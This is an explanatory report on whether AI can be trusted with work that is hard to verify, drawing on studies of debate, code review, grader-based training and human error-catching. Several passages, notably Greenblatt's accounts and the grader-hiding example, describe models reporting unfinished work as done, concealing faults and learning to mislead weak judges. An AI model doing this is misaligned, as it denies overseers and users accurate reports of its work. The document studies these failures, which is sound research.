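A correct proof can still be hard to use. Infobae reports that Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand a manuscript about one of his favourite problems, and that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can rely on Lean, but most mathematicians also want to know why it is true so that they can build on it.

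OpenAI has since tried recruiting experts to do this work. On 26 October it announced further results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slowly any program must solve certain NP problems. If the disproof holds, finding answers to those problems is easier than computer scientists thought, though it may still be hard. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the scientists who proposed the hypothesis joined a group that will examine and explain the result. OpenAI left the decision on publishing a claimed 1,147-page proof in quantum physics to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it.

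### Debate between AI systems

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is a way for someone to judge work they couldn't check alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, who may be a person, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The method relies on Christiano's point that a flaw is easier to confirm than to find.

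Suppose one AI claims that 1,024 invoices add up to $4.2 million and another says the total is wrong. A judge asks the first AI for the totals of the two halves, and the second AI chooses the half it thinks contains the error. They repeat this with smaller and smaller halves. After ten rounds they disagree about a single invoice, and the judge opens it and reads the number. The judge has settled the dispute by checking a few sums and one invoice.

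In theory, a debate between two advisers greatly extends what a judge can settle. Irving and his co-authors showed that if both sides argue perfectly, a judge with polynomial time can correctly answer any question in the class PSPACE. With only one adviser, the judge can settle only questions in NP. PSPACE contains all of NP, and also questions where the right answer is that no solution exists.

Experiments with AI debate are encouraging but limited. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker AI models acting as judges scored 76%, compared with 48%. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that judges did better with debate than with a single AI adviser arguing for a randomly assigned answer. But when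 the judge already had the same information as the debaters, debate wasn't consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. A manager reading a strategy memo is often in that position, because she has all the facts that anyone has but lacks a way to weigh them.

The invoice method also works only if somebody can locate the error. A dishonest debater can build a long argument from many plausible steps. The honest debater then knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step without an impossible amount of work. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate and proved mathematically that it prevents this under certain conditions, but those conditions may not hold for real arguments.

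Human debates are also a reason for caution. A participant in the discussion of Wentworth's essay pointed out that researchers have long argued about AI safety without reaching agreement, and that their arguments are the closest existing counterpart to AI systems debating the subject. Two AI debaters might argue about the Brazilian market more clearly than two consultants, but the directors would still have to judge how rivals will respond.

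### Who does the checking

If checking a result takes a tenth of the time needed to do the work by hand, a worker who delegates the task to an AI can save nine-tenths of her time on it. But if she uses the AI to produce ten times as much, checking it all takes her whole week. Catalini and colleagues' economic model predicts that firms in this position will skip checks, and recent studies of software development have found that human review is becoming less thorough.

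He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues traditionally review before it becomes part of the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

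| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests written per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. After allowing for company-wide changes, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output to about 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. Code changes also became larger, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

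The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from about 11% to about 32%, so the number without review grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. People were doing roughly the same amount of careful checking as before, though there was far more work to check.

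Quality didn't clearly decline. Developers had to reverse a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and soon after merging AI-written work they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. Supporters of delegation could conclude that much of the old reviewing was unnecessary or that the automated reviews were good enough. But He and colleagues can't rule out a decline in quality, because their measures miss unnoticed defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case, because it gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had many new projects.

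Public software projects have the same shortage of reviewers. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular projects, and 61% had no recorded review. AI agents also wrote 72% of the review comments. Some maintainers may have read the changes without leaving a comment, so the share that nobody read is probably lower than 61%.

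*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review generally declined as signs of AI automation increased, in data covering between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Reviewers were typically about eight percentage points less likely to look at AI-written changes than at others. The gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, which suggests it comes mainly from a few people who submit a lot of AI-written code. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on changes without any sign of AI, so the extra volume may be reducing the attention human work receives too.

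## Whether AI does worse at work that is hard to check

When AI produces more work than people can review, the quality of the unreviewed work matters a lot. Some AI researchers expect AI to do worst at work that is hard to check, because developers use checks to train the models. If they are right, restricting AI to checkable work mostly keeps it from work it does badly; otherwise, the restriction excludes work it would do well.

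### Verifier's law

In July 2025, Jason Wei proposed verifier's law, which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is for AI to learn. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His main example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* is AlphaEvolve, a Google system. When searching for the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size, AlphaEvolve proposed many arrangements, measured each one exactly, and built on the best. Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence," with AI much stronger on verifiable tasks than on others.

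The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy makes a similar argument in *Verifiability* (November 2025). He writes that in the 1980s, the best way to predict whether computers would take over a job was to ask whether somebody could write down its rules, as with typing or bookkeeping. For AI, he would ask whether a model can practise the task, which requires that it can start again after each attempt, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic score for each one. Mathematics and programming meet these conditions. The appliance maker's decision about Brazil meets none of them, because the firm enters the market once, waits years for the outcome, and has no automatic way to score it.

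For work that is hard to check, Karpathy thinks developers have to rely on weaker methods, such as having the model imitate human examples, or hope that skills carry over from tasks it could practise. Dario Amodei already sees skills carrying over. He and Karpathy agree about how training works and disagree mainly about how far the skills it teaches extend to other work.

Karpathy's examples of verifiable goals include the time people spend watching videos. A computer can measure that exactly, but a person may watch for an hour and regret it. So a developer can train AI effectively to increase a number that isn't quite what anybody wants.

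### How a model learns from a grader

Reinforcement learning is practice against a grader. Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at fixing bugs. In simplified form, the training works like this:

1. The model attempts the same fix 100 times. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
2. A program runs the project's tests on every attempt. Ten attempts pass and score 1, and the other 90 score 0, so the average score is 0.1.
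3. The training software makes the steps in each attempt more or less likely in future, in proportion to *score − average score*. That is +0.9 for an attempt that passed and −0.1 for one that failed.
4. The developer repeats this with thousands of other bugs.

The model gradually picks up whatever the successful attempts had in common. If all 100 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing, so practice works only on tasks the model sometimes gets right.

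The grader's speed matters because training takes many attempts. If running the tests takes ten seconds, 100 computers can grade 100,000 attempts in under three hours. In the GDPval study of professional work, Patwardhan and colleagues found that an expert took 109 minutes on average to assess an AI's work, at a cost of about $86. At that rate, grading 100,000 attempts would take one expert about 90 years of full-time work and cost $8.6 million.

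Grading mistakes slow the learning further. If a grader passes 95% of good attempts and 5% of bad ones, the gap between the two pass rates is 90 percentage points. If the grader is right only two times in three, the gap narrows to 33 points, and the developer needs many more attempts to find the same pattern.

### Why a weak grader rewards looking right

A grader's random mistakes tend to cancel out over enough attempts, but if its mistakes always favour the same kind of work, the model learns to produce that kind of work.

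Suppose an AI has failed to find some of the papers for a literature review. If it admits the gap, it scores 0. If it hides the gap, it scores 1 when the grader doesn't notice, which happens 40% of the time. Hiding the gap then earns 0.4 on average, so training makes hiding more common. The developer can subtract a penalty, *k*, whenever the grader catches a hidden gap:

*average score for hiding = (0.4 × 1) − (0.6 × k)*

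Hiding a gap stops being worthwhile once *k* is larger than about 0.67. If the grader misses 80% of hidden gaps, *k* has to be larger than 4, meaning the penalty must be more than four times the reward for success. A penalty that large is a problem because the grader will sometimes wrongly accuse an honest attempt. The developer also doesn't know how many hidden gaps the grader misses, because the gaps are hard for the developer to find too.

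This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. Training only has to favour attempts that score well, and when work is hard to check, more of those attempts will merely look good.

### Code that passes its tests

Programming should show this problem least, since automatic tests are among the best checks that exist. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with the judgments of the software's maintainers. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, of which 265 had passed the tests. The fixes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written them.

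The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so some rejections must reflect the reviewer's taste or mood. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

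Some of the rejected fixes were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or didn't solve the reported problem, so the tests also missed plain errors. This fits with AI doing better on work that automatic checks cover. But each model had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems, and doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code.

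Verifier's law is also about the speed of progress, and METR's evidence on that is weak. The maintainers' scores rose about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and was indistinguishable from zero. On one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

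METR ran a smaller comparison in 2025, using one model and 18 tasks, and its own staff reviewed the code. The human versions of those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the newer study, so the two results can't show a trend.

Newer models haven't obviously closed the gap. The best models of late 2026 failed almost half the time on FrontierCode, a benchmark that Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche* (September 2026) describes as testing whether code is ready to merge. The comparison reports scores of 54.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The tasks differ from METR's, though, and harder tasks would also lower the scores.

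### Work that looks finished

In the models that people use every day, weak graders might produce what Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls apparent-success-seeking. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), he writes that, in his experience, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often stopped early on long, difficult tasks, reported success and played down the problems.

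Greenblatt once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that it could handle several jobs at once and stop partway through them. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered hadn't changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it said it hadn't.

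On another occasion, a model ran a script to set up some new computers and told Greenblatt the job was done. The script had reported errors, which he discovered only when he tried to use the machines. A third model built a set of test questions that accidentally gave away part of the answer. It showed him a neat sample without mentioning the fault, but pointed it out immediately when he asked if there were any issues.

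A person who knew about a fault and stayed silent until asked would seem dishonest, but Greenblatt hesitates to say that of the models because he can't tell how aware of the fault they were while writing their reports. He suspects that the failures come from habits learned in training, and he doubts that the models are pursuing a hidden goal. His main evidence is that they tended to skip the parts that were hard and that a program couldn't easily test, as they would if graders had often missed such omissions.

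Using another copy of the model as a reviewer helped, but the worker's report sometimes convinced the reviewer that unfinished work was complete. Reviewers were much more likely to catch cheating when Greenblatt told them which kind to look for. Catalini and colleagues worry that an AI reviewer will share the worker's blind spots, and Greenblatt's experience shows that it can also fail by believing the worker's report. A firm could reduce the second risk by giving the reviewer the work without the report.

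All of this comes from one researcher who didn't count failures systematically. He gives the models unusually hard tasks and lets them work unsupervised for long periods, and he expects far fewer problems in ordinary programming with frequent human contact. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less. He also says that he often can't tell misleading behaviour from a lack of ability. That distinction matters for predicting whether a more able model would have the same problems, but it makes no difference to someone who receives an unfinished report marked as finished.

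Greenblatt thinks there is about a 70% chance that the behaviour he saw will be much rarer within a year, and about a 45% chance that it will be almost gone. But he thinks something similar is very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and a quick review doesn't help.

Results from OpenAI support the optimistic part of this forecast. According to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a summary by the analyst firm Futurum, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to claim work it hadn't done. But OpenAI was testing its own model and could count only the false claims it detected, so the results provide little evidence about the tasks on which Greenblatt expects the behaviour to last.

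### Professional tasks that experts grade

GDPval is the strongest evidence that AI can do well at work that has no automatic check. Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, such as writing a formatted guide to handling reservations at a private golf club in Hawaii. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

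Scores on the benchmark from Patwardhan and colleagues have risen quickly. The best model's share of wins and ties was 47.6% at the launch in September 2025, and GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro, the more powerful version, scored slightly lower at 82.3%, so differences of two or three points probably mean little. By November, OpenAI was using a harder successor to the benchmark. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 6.2 points on the new benchmark.

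A rise from under half to more than four-fifths in seven months is hard to reconcile with a strong version of verifier's law, under which AI should lag far behind on work that has no automatic check. But the law's supporters can reply that this work isn't very hard to check. An expert took 109 minutes to assess a result that would take 404 minutes to produce, so checking took about a quarter as long as doing the work. Experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, though, which limits how reliable their assessments were.

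The experts also judged only the documents, not the results of acting on them. A retail executive who worked on the tasks said they resembled her own work, including revenue forecasts and competitor analysis. Graders could assess the reasoning in such a forecast but not its accuracy. A high GDPval score is therefore good evidence that an AI can write a market-entry memo that an experienced reader would respect, but much weaker evidence that the firm should follow it.

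Presentation may account for part of the scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14% of comparisons when the result was plain text, but 48% for slides and 46% for PDFs. The Decoder suspects that attractive layouts swayed the experts. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks also come from different occupations, which could explain some of the difference. If The Decoder is right, GDPval partly rewards looking good, and training a model on such judgments would strengthen the effect.

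The tasks are also unusually well defined. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that the models did best when they were given the full brief, data and requirements, and worse in occupations that depend on working out what a client wants. In a separate test, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, and GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. A manager who asks for "a memo on Brazil" usually gives even less context than those shortened instructions did.

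When GPT-5 lost a comparison, a further group of experts most often judged its work acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29% of its losses as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. GPT-5 lost about 61% of comparisons, so roughly 18 in 100 of its results were unfit for use, including about two that were harmful or dangerously wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't rate the professionals' losing work this way, so the study doesn't show whether people made such errors less often.

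### Training without an automatic check

Developers can also train a model to grade work that no program can mark right or wrong. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had people rank a model's answers to ordinary requests. They trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its predictions as scores to train the first by reinforcement learning. This made the answers much more useful. People preferred them to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, about 85% of the time.

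A newer training method has an AI judge mark each answer item by item against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. In 2025, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained models this way on medical and scientific questions. These models did better on a set of medical conversations than models trained on a single overall mark from an AI judge. But the test also used rubrics, so the result mainly shows that training on rubrics improves rubric scores.

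For the memo on Brazil, a rubric might require the import duties, a sourced figure for market size, an assessment of at least three rivals, and a discussion of exchange rates. This would help catch omissions, which readers tend to overlook in a fluent memo. A memo could still include every item and reach the wrong conclusion, because the rubric can't contain the answer the firm is looking for.

The automatic grader that Patwardhan and colleagues built for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another (71%). It is much cheaper than human grading, so a developer could use it to grade thousands of attempts. Even so, Patwardhan and colleagues recommend human experts for the real measurements and list several of the grader's limitations. A grader that matches experts also repeats their mistakes, including a preference for tidy slides if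 The Decoder's suspicion is correct.

In a 2024 experiment, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on the approval of people who had only a few minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming tasks. After training, people approved more of the answers, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of incorrect answers that people approved rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks. The researchers could see this because they knew the correct answers, but a developer training a model to write strategy memos would see only the rise in approval.

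Training without an automatic check can clearly make AI better, but how much better depends on the grader. Ordinary requests and well-specified documents have fairly good human graders, and AI has improved on them quickly. At the other extreme, research directions have no reliable grader.

### Progress that a pass mark hides

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the AI and chip industries, released a harder test of professional work in November 2026. The test, GDPx, covers 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design, and gives a model up to eight hours per task. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, one finance task simulates a fund's purchase of about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the facts in about 2,000 files. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni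 Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that every model scored zero in law and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

SemiAnalysis was able to check this work, so the scores don't show that AI fails because work is hard to check. The tasks are long, and unlike in GDPval, the model has to find its own context. Safety filters also blocked some of the models' work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. The companies that wrote the tasks sell training data to AI developers, according to Tamindir, so they gain when a test shows that current models still need training.

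A pass-or-fail score can also hide progress. In an informal experiment from August 2026, one researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from the 2018 paper that introduced AI debate. In the 2018 experiment, a small image-recognition program has to identify a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. Two debaters take turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one.

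The researcher listed 14 things that a correct version had to do and gave each model three attempts. The number of requirements met rose steadily from GPT-3.5 onward, but nearly every attempt failed overall until GPT-5, when most succeeded, so the pass-or-fail results made the ability seem to appear suddenly. Some of the later attempts failed because of tiny errors. One lacked a minus sign on the lying debater's turns, so the two debaters ended up cooperating.

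A model learns nothing from pass-or-fail scores while all its attempts fail, as in the bug-fixing example. Once some attempts are partly right, a grader with 14 requirements can tell better ones from worse. The researcher therefore suspects that some tasks look impossible to verify today only because current models do them too badly for a check to distinguish between their attempts.

That may well be true of long programming jobs, but the experiment can't show that it's true of work that requires judgment. It covers one task, and a published paper had already described the right answer, which made it possible to list 14 requirements. Nobody can write such a list to separate a good research direction from a bad one. The paper or similar code may also have been in later models' training data.

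### Why the evidence runs out

Wei supports verifier's law partly by noting that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. He also observes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have his first four properties, such as an agreed answer and a fast check, and that benchmarks without them would struggle to become popular. This weakens his argument, because if almost nobody builds benchmarks for work that is hard to check, the solved benchmarks show that AI is good at verifiable work but include too little hard-to-check work for a comparison.

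Because strategy lacks benchmarks, a developer can advertise high scores that don't measure it, and a sceptic can mistake the absence of scores for a sign that AI is bad at it. Personal experience doesn't settle the matter either. Greenblatt could report only the failures he eventually discovered, and he may have missed others. An expert may also mark down a good recommendation because it is unfamiliar.

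Using unreliable judges pulls every score towards the middle. Suppose an expert picks the better of two pieces of work 70% of the time, and the AI's is truly better in a share *x* of cases. The AI's measured win rate is:

*0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.4x*

An AI that is truly better 90% of the time appears to win 66% of comparisons, and one that is better 10% of the time appears to win 34%. Real scores can be more extreme, because experts agree more easily when one piece is much better and because GDPval's headline figures count ties in the AI's favour. But the harder the work is to judge, the closer the scores of a strong AI and a weak one will be.

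Measurement goes wrong even for work with automatic checks. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it was abandoning the benchmark METR had used. The benchmark's problems had increasingly turned up in the models' training data, which makes the models look better than they are. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes the opposite error, in which tests from real projects can reject correct solutions because a developer wrote them to confirm one particular change. METR found valid fixes wrongly rejected in only one of 27 issues, but that was a small sample from three projects.

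### Slower progress and worse work

Verifier's law compares tasks with one another. It predicts that AI will improve faster at some than at others. Supporters of the checkable-only rule need a different comparison, between the AI and the person who would otherwise do the same task. Invented figures show how the two can come apart:

| Task | AI is right | Available person is right |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a bug | 95% | 85% |
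| Advising on market entry | 65% | 60% |

The AI is much worse at giving advice than at finding bugs, as verifier's law predicts, but it still gives better advice than the person. If the person were right 75% of the time, the firm should prefer the person, but verifier's law doesn't predict which of them gives better advice. Human advisers also learn slowly when feedback takes years, so the lack of checks that holds back an AI may hold them back too.

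GDPval is the only evidence here that compares AI directly with people. Two equally good professionals would each match or beat the other in at least half of comparisons, so a score of 84.9% suggests that graders thought the AI's work was better overall. That counts against the rule for well-specified documents. METR's study can't show whether AI does worse than people at code, because the human fixes had already been reviewed and the AI's hadn't. GDPx's low scores can't show this for law and finance either, since a junior analyst working alone for eight hours might fail most of the same tasks.

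But a less accurate adviser can be safer to rely on if she warns the client about her likely mistakes. Suppose an AI is right about 80 questions in 100 and presents all its answers with the same confidence. A human adviser is right about 70, but warns the client about 20 of the 30 she gets wrong. The AI leaves the client with 20 undetected errors and the human leaves ten. Greenblatt says he almost never saw a model volunteer that it might have done a poor job, and that he would consider a colleague who behaved like these models pathologically dishonest. If his experience is typical of work that is hard to check, the AI's failure to warn about possible errors is a better argument for the rule than any lack of ability. The rule's supporters would still have to show that human advisers give such warnings more often, and consultants who sell confident advice may not.

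## Whether people catch AI errors, and what missed errors have cost

If AI rarely warns people about its mistakes, the people who receive its work have to find them. The checkable-only rule allows a firm to delegate a literature review because somebody could open the cited papers, but this protects the firm only if somebody does open them and notices the errors. In experiments, people often miss errors, and court records show that some people never check.

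### How people respond to wrong answers

In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people across three experiments an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer that people can catch with a little arithmetic. Some participants could consult a chatbot, without knowing that the researchers had programmed it to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026).

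According to the psychology news site PsyPost, people solved about 46% of the puzzles on their own, 71% when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong. In the first experiment, those who opened the chat followed over 90% of its right answers and about 80% of its wrong ones, so they barely told the two apart. Having the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

Relying on the chatbot was reasonable, because on these figures it raises people's average score as long as the chatbot is right more than 37.5% of the time. But a check is supposed to catch the chatbot's errors, and the participants caught few of them.

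Paying people for correct answers helped only a little in an experiment by Capraro and colleagues, who deliberately used a model that was usually wrong on their questions. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that accuracy was 27% without the AI and 9% with it, and that payment raised accuracy with the AI to 16%. The share of participants who admitted they didn't know the answer fell from 44% without the AI to 3% with it, or 8% with payment. In Huang and colleagues' model, employees check too little because they have less to lose than the firm does. This experiment suggests that closing that gap with money would leave many errors in place.

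Trained professionals also follow wrong suggestions, although experience helps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

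| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares radiologists' results with right and wrong suggestions, so part of each drop may come from losing the help of a right suggestion rather than from being misled by a wrong one. The researchers also simulated the product, and hospitals probably wouldn't keep a real one that was wrong 30% of the time. A more accurate product would make fewer errors, but its users might watch it less closely.

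People also defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. This weakens the case for letting AI do uncheckable work under human supervision, because supervisors are likely to be least critical of that work.

Telling reviewers that an author used AI may not make them more careful. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), each participant reviewed four pieces of code. Three contained two to four planted bugs, and the fourth had none. A label on each gave the author's rank and said whether the author had used AI. The author's rank biased the ratings, but the AI label didn't. The experiment measured ratings, so it shows only that disclosure didn't lower the reviewers' opinion of the code.

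### Answers that win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which found that training raised people's approval but not accuracy, also measured how well people caught the trained models' errors. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and a second model trained on people's ratings graded it. Another model wrote programs, and its grader ran only the two easiest tests because a pilot study had found that people usually check a program with a few simple tests.

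The researchers then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten engineering and computing students ten minutes to judge each program. After training, the judges accepted more wrong answers in all three setups.

| Task | Rise in approval after training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, grader trained on ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
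| Story questions, grader trained on general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges of the programs tried at least as hard after the model was trained, spending 558 seconds on each program instead of 540. But the trained model's programs were less readable, and its wrong programs could pass every test a judge wrote. Three minutes is also very little time for the story questions. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), which take roughly 15 minutes to read, so the results on stories come from rushed reviewers.

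Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reported serious faults in the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* For more than 80% of the questions, the training software cut the story so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The grader never saw the stories. So the model had little chance to become more accurate, but it could still learn to sound more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults in one of the three setups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the test with human judges. Wen's team told them that it had limited the grader's information deliberately, because people who evaluate AI often lack the full facts too.

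The 2024 experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading, but better evidence about the judges, who accepted persuasive wrong answers regardless of how the model had learned to write them.

### Whether AI can help the reviewer

An AI assistant might make up for some of these weaknesses. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, judged each sentence and reported its confidence. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Crowd workers without help judged 75.1% correctly, or 80.6% when the researchers took the workers' majority vote.

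The AI did much worse on the 280 sentences it was least confident about, getting 60.5% right, while the crowd workers' majority vote got 71.3%. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing people the evidence from the AI's searches raised it to 91.3%. People relied too much on the assistant when it also showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Once the workers had improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping and the fuller versions of the assistant made them less accurate.

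The gain from 87.7% to 91.3% means about 69 fewer errors, and people reviewed only one sentence in seven to achieve it. But about 167 errors remained, and on the reported figures roughly 125 of them were in sentences that nobody reviewed because the AI was confident. A firm that has people check only the cases an AI flags as doubtful will miss the mistakes the AI makes confidently.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), a larger study that Jain also worked on, was less encouraging. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. It tested two kinds of help. In one, Claude Sonnet offered three possible answers in random order, with a reason for each. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident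 about. Each figure below is the accuracy of the most common answer among three people.

| Help | All questions | Questions that the AI alone got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | About 36% |
| Three possible answers | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions, partly filled in | 64.5% | 21.8% |

People with help were more accurate on questions the AI got right and less accurate on those it got wrong, so average accuracy hardly changed. On detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with three possible answers and 84.9% with smaller questions. Offering alternatives didn't make people look for the AI's mistakes. On the questions about lying, when the AI's top answer was wrong and another on the list was right, only 11% of people who picked from the list chose the right one. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish that the help caused the differences.

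People's unaided answers were still valuable. Claude Sonnet alone was right 65.3% of the time, but someone who had both its answers and the people's, and always knew which to believe, would have scored 78.0%. Two different AI models shared more of their mistakes than a model and a group of people did, which supports Catalini and colleagues' doubts about AI checkers. But it is hard to know which source to believe. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing. Even when they chose the best rule for each after seeing the results, the combined answers averaged 0.3 points worse than the better of the two sources.

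AI can also review the work itself. In a small test, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of five short programs. Claude found every textbook bug, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. For bugs that only somebody familiar with the field would recognise, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, and a panel of four models from three families showed the same range. One such program used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. All five reviews raised an unrelated concern and declared the program correct. Code alone may not show which method its owner wanted, so another AI reviewer might also miss such a bug.

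An AI review can make the human review worse. Matthias Fahn and Jin Li, writing for the University of Hong Kong, cite evidence that people examine work less carefully once an algorithm has checked it. So the catch rates of the two reviews can't simply be added together.

### Errors that reached courts and clients

The best public record of missed AI errors comes from the courts. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six rulings that didn't exist. When the court questioned them, they submitted copies of the rulings, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

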